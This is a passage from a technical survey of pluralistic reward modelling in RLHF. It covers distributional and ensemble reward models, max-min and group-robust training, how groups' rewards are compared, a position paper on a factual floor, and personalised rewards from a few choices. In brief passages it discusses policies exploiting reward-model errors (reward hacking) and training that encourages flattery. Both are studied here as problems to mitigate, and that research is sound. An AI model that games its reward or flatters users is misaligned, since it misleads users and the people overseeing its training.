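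The opening example has a worse ambiguity. The categorical version can fit all three 60–40 splits exactly if A gets the top score with probability 60% and the bottom score otherwise, B always gets a middle score, and C gets a score just below B's with probability 60% and just above it otherwise. A then looks far more divisive than C. But the fit is equally good if C gets the extreme scores and A the moderate ones. The people in the example are just as divided over A as over C. The model also draws each answer's score independently, so it can't represent that the people who love A are the ones who put C last.

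Fang and colleagues avoid the scaling problem by adding two coarse labels to each answer, which record whether its quality passes a low threshold and a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and two answers each pass the high threshold half the time, so both have a mean of 1. If the first passes the low threshold 84% of the time and the second 69%, their standard deviations must be 1 and 2. They report better reward models and policies on four datasets whose annotators disagreed. However, the labels came from other reward models and AI judges, so one scorer's quality ratings partly determine how much people appear to disagree.

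Repeated ratings by people are better evidence. Zhang and colleagues trained distributional models on all the individual judgements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Single-score models gave similar rewards whether annotators agreed or not, while the distributional models could identify the divisive answers. On HelpSteer2, where annotators rated each answer separately, a model trained on the full five-point ratings did this best.

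A bell curve also has only one peak. If half the raters give an answer 0 out of 4 and half give it 4, a bell curve fitted to their scores peaks at 2, a score nobody gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids choosing a shape in advance. Its model processes the prompt and answer with a frozen language model, then starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a score remains. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 scores, which can form any number of clusters.

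They checked the clusters against HelpSteer2's repeated ratings. On helpfulness, 43% of answers had ratings at least two points apart, and 24% had both low and high ratings. The model's scores formed separate clusters for 37.6% of answers whose human ratings were within a point of each other, and for 63.2% of those with polarised ratings, so the clusters follow disagreement only loosely. For helpfulness, the model's predicted spreads were closer to the human ones than those of a baseline that gave every answer the dataset's overall distribution. For correctness, the baseline was slightly better on two of three measures.

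### An ensemble that splits the way people do

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train several reward models, each with a consistent ranking of its own. Reward model j has a weight w_j, and the weights add up to 1. The ensemble's prediction for a pair is the total weight of the models that score A above B:

p̂(A, B) = sum of w_j over the models with r_j(A) > r_j(B).

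The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair A and B, p̂ equals the share of people who prefer A to B. Two models are enough for the opening example, one with weight 0.6 that ranks A, B, C and another with weight 0.4 that ranks C, B, A. The method needs several annotators per pair but no record of who made each choice.

A perfectly calibrated ensemble always exists, since a developer could in principle use one reward model per person. For one prompt with m possible answers, m(m − 1)/2 + 1 models are enough, which is 46 for ten answers. But Halpern and colleagues prove that finding such an ensemble is NP-hard even for a single prompt whose vote shares are known exactly, so no algorithm can find one efficiently in every case unless P = NP.

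Approximate calibration needs far fewer models. Suppose we pick k people at random and give each one's reward a weight of 1/k. If a share p of the population prefers A, the share in the sample has an average squared error of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Some choice of k people must do at least as well as the average, so an ensemble of k models with at most that error exists. For eight models the bound is 0.031, or a typical error of about 18 percentage points. For 25 models the typical error is 10 points.

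An ensemble can have a low average error and still leave out a minority. If it omits a group that makes up 10% of the population and matches everyone else perfectly, each vote share is off by at most 10 points, so the squared error is at most 0.01. The paper also shows how to remove "outlier" models, those that disagree with the population much more often than the best possible model does, without losing much calibration. This is meant to exclude views that most people would strongly reject, but it can also remove a model that faithfully represents a minority. If 90% of people always agree with one another and 10% always want the opposite, the minority's model disagrees with a randomly chosen person 90% of the time, compared with 10% for the majority's model, and a strict enough cut-off would remove the minority's model.

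In practice, Halpern and colleagues build ensembles by training the models one after another. The first learns to predict vote shares instead of majority labels. Each later model learns to predict the remaining error, and the algorithm then readjusts all the weights. If 60% of people prefer A and the ensemble so far gives A 100%, the remaining error is −0.4, which pushes the next model towards B.

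They trained ensembles of up to eight models, starting from Llama-3-8B, on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, a set of Reddit summaries and PersonalLLM. PersonalLLM uses ten reward models in place of annotators. They measured the squared error on new prompts and compared it with the lowest error possible for a single model that puts all its weight on one answer. For a 60–40 split, that minimum is 0.4², or 0.16. Two to four models were enough to get below the single-model minimum on every dataset, and the gains tapered off at around six.

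An average squared error below 0.16 doesn't show that an ensemble predicts votes better than an ordinary reward model, because an ordinary reward model also predicts probabilities. In the opening example, the compromise of 57%, 57% and 63% has an average squared error of only about 0.001. The ensemble's advantage is that a developer can train a separate policy on each of its rankings.

It is less clear how different those policies would be. Halpern and colleagues took the answer each reward model scored highest out of 100 by the same language model. The models ranked the answers differently, but for "Is the bible based upon facts?" the top answers from the first five models were all cautious and neutral, and varied mainly in emphasis and length. This may be partly because none of the 100 answers was bolder.

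The ensemble's rankings also may not match those of any real group. Different populations can produce the same comparisons, as with the 50–50 splits earlier, so the ensemble may learn the rankings of a population other than the one that made the comparisons.

### Disagreement or too little data?

Many researchers instead use ensembles to find out where a reward model lacks data. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares such methods. The usual method trains several models on the same task from different starting points and treats the differences between their scores as a measure of uncertainty.

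With enough data, models trained this way should nearly all agree that people split 60–40. A pairwise calibrated ensemble would still divide its weight 60–40, because the people are divided. Siththaranjan and colleagues likewise point out that their spreads needn't shrink to a single score even with unlimited data.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses an ensemble to estimate uncertainty from lack of data, and the variation in annotators' ratings to estimate disagreement. It uses both to discount scores, on the assumption that a reward is more likely to be wrong where annotators disagree. That makes sense if annotators are all trying to measure the same thing, but if they want different things, the discount penalises an answer because people disagree about it.

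Inconsistent annotators also make a spread of scores harder to interpret. In the harmfulness ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, people who contradicted themselves more were systematically more permissive. Their ratings would widen the spread and shift its centre, and could be mistaken for those of a group with more permissive values.

### What should a policy do with a contested answer?

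One option is to avoid it. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a cautious score to use in place of the ordinary reward:

cautious score = −β log( average of exp(−r/β) ),

where the average is over the spread of possible rewards r. As β grows this approaches the plain average, and as β approaches zero it approaches the lowest reward in the spread. For a bell curve it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. They designed it to stop a policy from exploiting a reward model's mistakes, but a developer could equally apply it to a spread that comes from disagreement.

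In the college-aid example, that would hurt the students who need help. Suppose a reward model has learned the true utilities of including the Pell Grant information: −1 for the 80% of users with high incomes and +10 for the other 20%. Leaving it out has a utility of 0.

| Rule (with β = 1) | Score for including the information | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.2 | Include |
| 0.01-quantile | −1 | Leave out |
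| Cautious score | −0.78 | Leave out |
| Mean minus variance/2 | −8.5 | Leave out |

The average gives the right decision, and all three cautious rules reverse it to spare the majority a minor annoyance. The last rule gives a score far below the worst outcome for anyone. Hahami and colleagues warn that the bell-curve formula can produce such scores when β is small. The formula also counts a large benefit as a risk. If low-income students gained 100 instead of 10, the variance would rise enough to lower the score to about −800.

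Risk aversion protects a minority that an answer would harm, but not one that it would help, and comparisons can't always distinguish the two. We could instead say that including the information is worth 0 to everyone, and leaving it out is worth +1 to high-income users and −10 to low-income ones. Every choice and every difference in utility is the same as before, but now all the cautious rules lead to including the information. The decision depends on which answer has the spread of utilities, and so on how good each answer is for each person in absolute terms. It is clear which answer should count as risky for jailbreaks, where a refusal is a sensible safe option, but not for most contested questions.

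The gains from caution can also be small. When Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.4 standard deviations from each answer's mean, accuracy at picking the best answer rose by less than 0.4 points in every test. Abstaining worked better, as accuracy rose from 80.8% to 88.1% when their model skipped the 30% of helpfulness comparisons with the least certain predictions. These tests count one answer as correct, so they show that a wide spread can indicate a mistake, but not how to treat a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers read the answers with wide spreads before deciding what to do, which at least gives them a chance to notice why people disagree.

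Halpern and colleagues suggest three ways to use an ensemble without suppressing contested answers: sample one policy in proportion to its weight, show the user answers from several policies, or choose the policy that suits the user. Sampling produces the proportions that preference matching aims for, but it would be a poor choice for the college chatbot. If a policy with a weight of 20% mentions the grant and the others don't, each reply to a low-income student has an 80% chance of leaving it out. Showing several answers would tell all of these students about the grant, though everyone else would have a little more to read.

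Choosing a policy to suit the user would spare high-income students even that. But the developer would need to know which users have which preferences. A spread of scores shows only that people disagree, and a calibrated ensemble adds only the proportions.

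## What happens when each group gets its own reward?

If a dataset records who made each choice, a developer can sort annotators into groups and fit a separate reward for each. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares this to replacing a single-winner election with a multi-winner one. The comparison fits if the developer keeps several policies and knows which one suits each user, but a developer with a single model for everybody still needs a rule for combining the groups' rewards.

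### How MaxMin-RLHF works

MaxMin-RLHF is the method that Chakraborty and colleagues proposed alongside their impossibility theorem. The developer chooses a number of clusters and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm then repeats two steps until the clusters stop changing:

1. For each annotator, multiply together the probabilities that a cluster's reward model gives to that person's choices, and put the person in the cluster with the largest product.
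2. Refit each reward model with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, using only the choices of the people now in its cluster.

Suppose an annotator made three choices. Cluster 1's model gives those choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, for a product of 0.168. Cluster 2's model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, for a product of 0.048. The annotator joins cluster 1 because its product is higher, even though cluster 2's model gives the third choice a higher probability.

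Policy training then maximises

the lowest group's average reward − β · KL(policy ‖ reference model).

At each step, the algorithm computes each group's average reward under the current policy and updates the policy to raise the lowest. When a different group has the lowest average, the algorithm switches to that group. The aim comes from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which judges an outcome by how well the worst-off do.

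### The tests

Chakraborty and colleagues first had GPT-2, a small language model, write film reviews. In the training data, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive reviews that were too long, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy case because the two preferences are compatible.

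The larger test used Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and the three pairs of GPT-4-simulated groups from the earlier single-reward experiments. Each pair had 60 training users, split evenly between the two groups, and the algorithm sorted all of them correctly by the fourth round. As before, GPT-4 compared each policy's answers to 50 prompts with the original model's. In the table, "majority" and "minority" refer to the groups' roles in the 10:1 mix.

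| Groups differ over | Judged by | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward, 1:1 mix | One reward, 10:1 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading level | Majority | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| | Minority | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Length | Majority | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| | Minority | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Friendliness | Majority | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| | Minority | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

With 50 prompts, the standard error is about 7 points for each win rate and about 10 points for the difference between two win rates. The 15-point lead for the reading-level minority could therefore be due to chance. Averaged over the three pairs, the minority's lead over the 10:1 policy is 12 points. That is about two standard errors if the three tests are treated as independent, which is a generous assumption because they used the same prompts.

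The 10:1 column also isn't a like-for-like comparison, since MaxMin-RLHF learned from equal numbers of users in each group. Against a single reward trained on the 1:1 mix, MaxMin-RLHF leads in all six rows, but by only 0.8 to 8.0 points. Much of its apparent advantage in the 10:1 column may therefore come from balanced data rather than from separate rewards or the max-min rule. A win rate above 50% for both groups also doesn't mean both got the style they wanted, because an answer that is better overall than the original model's can win by either group's standard.

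### Do the clusters match real groups?

Sorting users who each follow a one-sentence instruction is much easier than sorting people, and the algorithm was given the number of groups. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) replaces the all-or-nothing assignment with probabilities. In the earlier example, if the two clusters are equally large, the annotator belongs to cluster 1 with probability 0.168/(0.168 + 0.048), or 78%. That person's choices then count 78% towards training cluster 1's policy and 22% towards cluster 2's. The method, EM-DPO, trains these policies without reward models.

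Neither version can find groups that the data don't distinguish. Suppose 100 people each choose once between the same two answers, and they split 50–50. If EM-DPO starts by guessing that type 1 picks A 60% of the time and type 2 picks it 40% of the time, it gives the people who picked A a 60% chance of being type 1 and the others a 40% chance. Refitting again gives type 1 a 60% chance of picking A, so the algorithm returns its starting guess. It would also return a starting guess of 90% and 10%. All-or-nothing assignment is worse here because it puts everyone who picked A in one cluster and everyone who picked B in the other, so it finds two unanimous groups even if all 100 people chose by tossing a coin.

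Chidambaram and colleagues prove that one choice between two answers per person can't identify the types, however many people take part. One choice among three answers per person is enough if each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features. Several choices per person also help in practice, because a person's type shows up as a pattern across their choices. But Shirali and colleagues warn that this clustering lacks guarantees and needs extra assumptions to identify types. They suggest that fitting a reward for each person and then combining the rewards may be more practical where the data allow it.

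Forced choices also make disagreement harder to interpret. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) asks whether a recorded split reflects lasting differences between people or hides people who would have declined to choose. A "no preference" option would help separate the two, and would stop a clustering algorithm from mistaking indifferent answers for a group with shared preferences.

### Sharing what groups have in common

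Separate rewards are also hard to learn for small groups. If a minority supplies 1% of 10,000 comparisons, its reward model has only 100 to learn from. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) repeated the film-review test with minorities of different sizes. They found that MaxMin-RLHF brought the two groups close to parity only when the minority share reached about 20%.

Their alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, assumes that groups care about many of the same qualities and differ in how they weigh them. Group u's reward is

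r_u(x, y) = φ(x, y) · B w_u,

where φ is a list of d numbers that a language model computes from the prompt and answer. The matrix B combines these into K shared features, and w_u holds the group's K weights, which are positive or zero and add up to 1. Everyone's comparisons help to fit B. If d is 1,000 and K is 16, a small group has to supply enough data to fit 16 numbers instead of 1,000. Policy training then uses the max-min rule as before.

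The researchers tested this on film reviews and on a grade-school maths test. For the reviews, the majority wanted brevity, and the minority put 70% of the weight on a positive tone and 30% on brevity. In maths, both groups put 20% of the weight on correctness. The majority otherwise wanted short answers, while the minority wanted guiding questions. The table gives the minority's average score.

| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, SharedRep-RLHF | Maths, MaxMin-RLHF | Maths, SharedRep-RLHF |
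|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing features helped the smallest minorities most, but in maths it hurt once the minority reached 15%. A max-min policy trained on the true scores got 0.81 for reviews and 0.41 for maths, well above both methods. In maths, MaxMin-RLHF did better for a 1% minority than for a 5% one, which suggests that results vary a lot from one training run to the next.

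A group with no comparisons provides no information about its weights, so Mukherjee and colleagues can't be right in general that a group's estimation error shrinks with the size of the whole dataset, whatever the group's own size. The formula also doesn't force any sharing when K is at least the number of groups, because B can then hold a separate column for each group. This was the case in the experiments, which had two groups and set K to 2 for reviews and 16 for maths. Any real gain must therefore come from how training moves through the possible solutions, rather than from a restriction on what the model can represent.

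### Changing the weights instead of the rewards

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid separate rewards. (Their method shares the initials GRPO with an unrelated reinforcement-learning algorithm.) They add the name of the user's group to the prompt, train one policy with the DPO loss, and minimise the loss of whichever group has the highest. Each group has a weight, and after every round

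new weight ∝ old weight × exp(step size × the group's loss).

Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.7 and 0.4. With a step size of 0.5, ten rounds would raise the higher-loss group's weight to 82% if the losses stayed the same. In practice, that group's loss falls as training concentrates on it, and the weights settle. Another parameter lets the developer mix this worst-group loss with the average loss.

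Because the policy is given the group's name, it can answer each group differently instead of compromising between them. Ramesh and colleagues prove that their worst-group objective has the same ideal policy as ordinary training with group names. The weights therefore matter only when the model can't fit every group well because it lacks data, capacity or training time. In simulations where groups differed only in size, weighting each group by the inverse of its size did nearly as well.

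They also trained Gemma-2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 questions per country. They used IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the chosen and rejected answers instead of widening it indefinitely. Over five runs, adaptive weights lowered the loss for the worst-performing country and raised its accuracy. The second and fifth groups needed the extra weight. If the numbering follows the paper's order of countries, these are Egypt and Japan. In that case, giving more weight to smaller groups would have missed Japan, which had the most data.

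However, for every question, the researchers treated the most popular option in a country as the winner and a randomly chosen other option as the loser. A 45% minority within Nigeria therefore disappears from the data, just as it would under a majority vote.

### Which group is worst off?

Max-min methods have to compare one group's reward with another's, and human choices don't provide a common scale. Suppose a majority makes up 80% of users and a minority makes up 20%, with these utilities:

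| Answer | Majority | Minority | Average over people | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

If the policy must always give the same answer, the average picks A and max-min picks C. Adding 1 to all the minority's rewards leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the minority would make exactly the same choices. But the lower of the two groups' rewards is now 1 for A, 0 for B and 0.6 for C, so max-min picks A, the minority's least favourite answer. The average still picks A, because the change raises the average reward of all three answers by 0.2.

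The average has a different weakness because the Bradley-Terry model fits larger reward gaps when choices are more consistent. If the minority chose three times as consistently, its fitted rewards would triple, and C's average would rise to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1.8 = 0.84, above A's 0.80. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) raises the same problem for rewards inferred from behaviour. Adding a constant to a person's reward, or multiplying it by a positive number, doesn't change their best policy, so the paper favours rules that are unaffected by either operation.

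The methods deal with this in different ways:

- MaxMin-RLHF compares the groups' raw average rewards. The published algorithm has no step that puts them on a common scale, so which group counts as worst off can depend on an arbitrary constant in each reward model.
- SharedRep-RLHF has the same difficulty, which Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that requiring rewards to be weighted sums of known features makes comparisons between groups well defined. It does, but the result depends on how the developer measures the features. Suppose one group loses a point for every 100 words and another gains a point. A 300-word answer gives them −3 and +3. If the developer measures length from 500 words instead of from zero, the same answer gives them +2 and −2, and the other group is now worst off.
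- Group Robust Preference Optimization compares losses, which depend only on reward gaps, so constants cancel. But a high loss can mean that a group is inconsistent or divided, not that the policy serves it badly. A group that splits 50–50 has a loss of at least 0.69 however good the model is, while one that splits 90–10 can reach 0.33. The weights would keep moving towards the first group even when the policy could do nothing more for it.
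- Chidambaram and colleagues compare regret, meaning how much less reward a group gets from the shared policy than from a policy trained for that group alone. Constants cancel here too. In the example, A gives the minority a regret of 1, B gives the majority a regret of 1, and C gives each group 0.4, so the rule picks C before and after the shift. Stretching still matters. If the minority's rewards were ten times larger, C would give it a regret of 4, and B would become the choice with the smallest worst regret.

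Regret seems the best of the four for a developer who wants a compromise, provided that the groups choose about equally consistently.

Another option is to rescale each group's rewards so that its worst available outcome scores 0 and its best scores 1. This removes both shifts and stretches, but it also treats mild and intense preferences alike. In the college-aid example, the 10 units that a low-income student gains from the grant information and the 1 unit that a high-income user loses would each become 1. The scale also depends on answers that nobody wants. If the table included an answer D, worth −9 to the majority and 0 to the minority, the majority's scores would become 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.96 for C. Max-min would then pick B because both groups would score at least 0.9, although the majority's real utility from B would still be 0.

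### Average, worst-off or proportional?

Even with a perfect common scale, developers would have to decide what to aim for. Alamdari and colleagues adapt a proportional rule from voting theory, the proportional veto core, under which a group making up x% of people can veto x% of the possible policies. The rule uses only each group's ranking of policies, so shifting or stretching a group's reward scale has no effect. If the policy in the example can vary its answers, the possible policies are all mixtures of A, B and C. The majority can veto the 80% of mixtures it likes least, and the minority can veto the 20% it likes least. The remaining efficient policies give C between 58% and 71% of the time and A otherwise. The table uses the remaining policy with the highest average.

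| Aim | Policy | Majority's utility | Minority's utility | Average over people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | Always A | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Max-min | Always C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Each group's favourite, in proportion | A 80%, B 20% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Proportional veto | A 42%, C 58% | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.68 |

Maximizing the average does the most good in total and gives every person the same weight. But it always leaves the minority with nothing, and that 20% of people can reasonably object to a system that never serves them. Max-min protects them, but the majority can lose far more than the minority gains. Suppose A and C were the only answers, and A were worth 0.59 to the minority instead of 0. Max-min would still pick C, so each person in the majority would lose 0.4 and each person in the minority would gain 0.01. It would do this even if the minority were one person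 in a thousand.

The proportional veto has about the same average as sampling each group's favourite, but gives the minority considerably more because it uses the compromise answer. It is harder to compute because it requires estimating what fraction of all possible policies a group prefers to a given one. Alamdari and colleagues developed it for decision problems much smaller than text generation. Like Borda count, it does not directly account for how strongly people feel.

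*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, a survey by Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), notes that the behavior of group methods depends strongly on the developer's chosen aim, and that groups may misreport their preferences to influence the result. Max-min is vulnerable to such misreporting. If the minority claimed that C was worth only 0.5 to it, the rule would give B 9% of the time and C 91%. The minority's true utility would rise from 0.60 to 0.64, and the majority's would fall to 0.55.

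The outcome in this example depends on C being a good compromise. If C were worth only 0.3 to each group, max-min would alternate between A and B, giving each group 0.5 on average. For a chatbot, a compromise on reply length is usually easy to find, but there may be none on whether to help with a contested request.

### People who belong to several groups

The result of max-min depends on how the developer divides people into groups. A different division can change who counts as worst off, although it doesn't change a population average. Suppose a population contains groups of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the developer asks for two clusters. The smallest group will probably be merged into one of the others, so its members will have no separate reward in the max-min calculation.

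Grouping people by nationality or age avoids the guesswork of clustering, but people within each group differ widely. The Community Alignment survey found people with every combination of values in all five of its countries. A reward for "Indian users" would average over their different values, just as a single reward averages over everyone's.

MaxMin-RLHF and SharedRep-RLHF also put each annotator in exactly one group. Someone might agree with one cluster about tone and another about politics, and the algorithm would assign them according to whichever choices had more effect on the product. The probabilities in EM-DPO don't solve this, because a 78% membership is the estimated chance that a person belongs to one type, not the share of their views that fit it. Ten independent two-way disagreements give 1,024 combinations of views, far too many for each to have its own reward. The GLHF algorithm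 can handle overlapping groups, but only those that the developer names in advance. Shared features are more promising in principle, since a group's weights can combine tastes it shares with several other groups.

### Should some preferences be excluded?

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in the workshop paper *Position*, reject the assumption behind all these aims that every group's preferences deserve some weight. They want AI systems to have a fixed floor that no group's preferences can override. They propose that a system should solve the user's problem as competently as possible, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and respect for the rule of law. Above the floor, they divide pluralism into two kinds. A model should adapt both surface conventions, such as language and formality, and its advice on real trade-offs, such as individual freedom against duty to family, where no outside standard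 shows that one side is right.

Their evidence is that harmful preferences are common. Fewer than half of survey respondents in Iraq and Lebanon say that accepting a bribe is never justifiable, and about 30% of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. Some of their other figures are less relevant, such as the finding that about nine in ten respondents in four Middle Eastern countries report that people often get jobs through personal connections, because someone can report a practice without approving of it.

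The argument matters especially for max-min, which trains the policy to satisfy the worst-off group regardless of what that group wants. If a small group is satisfied only by answers that support a conspiracy theory, other groups may outweigh it in an average, but max-min will keep pushing the policy towards the theory. A minimum standard of factual accuracy would remove those answers before any comparison between groups.

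One objection Kazeev and Phan consider is that a floor lacks democratic legitimacy, since nobody voted for it. They reply that majorities have often supported unjust rules, and that "aggregate preference" in practice means the preferences of whoever the annotation budget happened to cover. The second point is fair, but it is as much an argument for better sampling as for a floor. They also suggest publishing the floor with reasons and letting affected communities challenge it, which would meet part of the objection.

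Others object that users will leave a model that corrects them and switch to one that flatters them. Kazeev and Phan answer that AI companies already treat flattery as a defect, even though the companies' own training encourages it.

The charge of cultural bias is more serious, because accuracy, honesty and the rule of law may look like one tradition's values presented as everyone's. Kazeev and Phan concede that their defence comes from within a tradition. They reply that each part of the floor has a test other than popularity. Accuracy is checked against facts, competence against results, honesty against the model's own beliefs, and the rule of law by whether laws are applied predictably.

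This reply works for false claims and bribery, but not for all of Kazeev and Phan's own examples. Physical punishment of children at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, and a model could recommend it there without lying or breaking the law. Of the floor's four parts, only competence could rule it out, through the evidence that it harms children, and that requires deciding which results matter. Kazeev and Phan say that choosing between contested goals is a legitimate value trade-off. They also want to exclude support for caste segregation, which none of the four parts clearly forbids in private life. A floor that excluded it would need something like a list of rights, which has no outside test of the kind they use to answer the charge of bias.

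Most disagreements between annotators, such as those over length, would be between answers that any plausible floor allows, so a developer who adopted a floor would still have to choose between the average, max-min and proportional aims. Rescaling rewards after the floor has removed answers can also change the result. Suppose the floor rules out B, the minority's favourite in the example, and the developer then rescales each group's rewards to run from 0 to 1. C is now the minority's best available answer and the majority's worst, so max-min gives A and C equally often. On the original scale, the minority's utility falls from 0.6 to 0.3, even though C, the answer it got before, is still allowed. Fixing the scale before removing answers avoids this.

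## Can a reward model learn one person's preferences from a few choices?

Two people in the same group can want different things, but training a separate reward model for each person would take far more comparisons than anyone is willing to make. Methods for learning personal rewards instead use many people's choices to learn which qualities of an answer people care about, then use a few choices from a new person to estimate how much that person cares about each quality.

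### Three choices and two qualities

Suppose that brevity and warmth are the only qualities anyone cares about, and that a person's reward is

r = w · brevity + (1 − w) · warmth.

The only unknown is w, which lies between 0 and 1. Each comparison of a briefer answer with a warmer one tests whether w is above or below some value:

| Briefer answer's lead in brevity | Warmer answer's lead in warmth | Reward gap | The person picks | So w is probably |
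|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8w − 4 | the briefer answer | above 0.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 8w − 6 | the warmer answer | below 0.75 |
| 3 | 5 | 8w − 5 | the briefer answer | above 0.625 |

If people always picked the answer with the higher reward, these three choices would place w between 0.625 and 0.75. Real choices are noisier. If they follow the Bradley-Terry model and every value of w was equally likely beforehand, the probability that w is in that range is only 30%. But the probability that this person cares more about brevity than warmth has risen from 50% to 92%, which is often all the information a chatbot needs.

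In practice, the model has to learn which qualities matter from the training users' choices. If it doesn't learn one, such as humour, it can't use a new person's choices to estimate how much they care about it.

### Low-rank rewards

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, extend the example to K qualities:

r_i(x, y) = w_i1 · R_1(x, y) + … + w_iK · R_K(x, y).

The basis rewards R_1 to R_K are the same for everyone, and person i's weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. Training fits the basis rewards and all the training users' weights together, using the Bradley-Terry loss. For a new person, the method keeps the basis rewards fixed and fits only that person's K weights. In the experiments, each basis reward is a weighted sum of 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model computes for every answer, so fitting a new person from scratch would mean estimating 4,096 weights. SharedRep-RLHF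 uses almost the same formula for groups.

In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) propose a similar method called PReF, which also allows negative weights. They found training unstable, partly because many combinations of weights and basis rewards make identical predictions. For example, doubling every weight and halving every basis reward leaves the predictions unchanged. PReF therefore starts from a singular value decomposition, which approximates the table of users' choices with a few underlying patterns, and then penalises large weights.

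PReF also chooses which questions to ask. It finds the mixture of qualities for which its estimate of the user's preferences is least certain, then generates two answers that differ in that mixture. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

### Ideal points and hidden vectors

A weighted sum of brevity and warmth implies that a person who likes short answers always prefers a shorter one. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, instead give each person an ideal point, a description of the answer they would like best. The probability of choosing A over B is

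h( ‖f(B) − f(a_i)‖² − ‖f(A) − f(a_i)‖² ), where a_i = w_i1 p_1 + … + w_iK p_K.

Here f converts descriptions of answers into positions in a learned space, h is an increasing function such as the logistic, and the p's are prototype ideal points that everyone shares. Suppose answers differ only in length, and the prototypes are 100 and 300 words. Someone with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 has an ideal length of 150 words, and would choose a 120-word answer over a 60-word or 250-word one. The model again needs only K weights for a new person. In another version of PAL, the ideal point depends on the prompt.

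Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, introduced, doesn't fit any weights for a new person. A network called an encoder reads a few of their choices and returns a probability distribution over a hidden vector v, which summarises their preferences. The reward model takes v as an extra input. Training minimises

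− average of log σ( r(x, chosen, v) − r(x, rejected, v) ) + KL( encoder's distribution ‖ starting distribution ),

with v drawn from the encoder's distribution. The KL term here has nothing to do with the KL penalty on the policy. It discourages the encoder from reading too much into a few choices, but it can also cause posterior collapse, in which the encoder returns much the same distribution for everyone and the reward model ignores v.

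Poddar and colleagues found that the scale of the learned rewards varied widely with v, which made it hard to train one policy for all users. They therefore replaced each answer's reward with its average predicted chance of beating other answers for that person, which is always between 0 and 1. This is close to a Borda count with one voter, and it likewise compresses strong preferences.

In the language tests, VPL used between two and eight choices per user. One test simulated two kinds of user, who judged answers by either helpfulness or honesty. With a small GPT-2 model, VPL predicted 74.8% of choices correctly, compared with 49.8% for a single shared reward. With four kinds of user, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%. These gains exaggerate the benefit, because the researchers removed the pairs on which all the simulated users agreed, leaving a shared reward little to learn. The test also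 used the same kinds of user as training, so it doesn't show how well VPL predicts the choices of people with new tastes.

### How much do real people gain?

PAL also did well in simulations. When the researchers added colour filters to images to simulate two groups with opposite tastes, it reached 95.2% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a shared reward. On OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries, which real annotators made, accuracy for annotators in the training data rose only from 59.3% with one prototype to 59.7% with five. Chen and colleagues point out that OpenAI gave its annotators strict instructions and kept those who agreed with its researchers, which would have removed much of the variety in preferences. For new annotators, Chen and colleagues used an average ideal point and fitted no weights, so that part of the test didn't involve personalisation.

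Bose and colleagues compared the methods on new users, estimating each user's weights or vector from a few of that user's choices. Each simulated user in the table closely follows one of ten existing reward models.

| Method | Simulated users (9 choices each) | Reddit annotators (50 choices each) | PRISM participants (about 4 choices each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared reward | 86.4% | 64.3% | 61.0% |
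| VPL | 86.5% | 62.7% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 86.5% | 63.8% | 59.0% |
| LoRe | 93.3% | 66.7% | 71.0% |

VPL and PAL did worse than a shared reward model at predicting new people's choices in both real datasets. On PRISM, PAL predicted 70.8% of new choices by people in its training data, so it had learned something about those people that didn't help it predict other people's choices. LoRe scored 71.0% for both groups.

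The Reddit figures come from training on 150 comparisons per annotator. LoRe's lead over the shared reward fell from 6.2 points with 100 comparisons to 2.4 with 150, because the shared reward improved more from the extra data. Some of the apparent benefit of personalisation in small datasets may therefore come from a poorly trained baseline.

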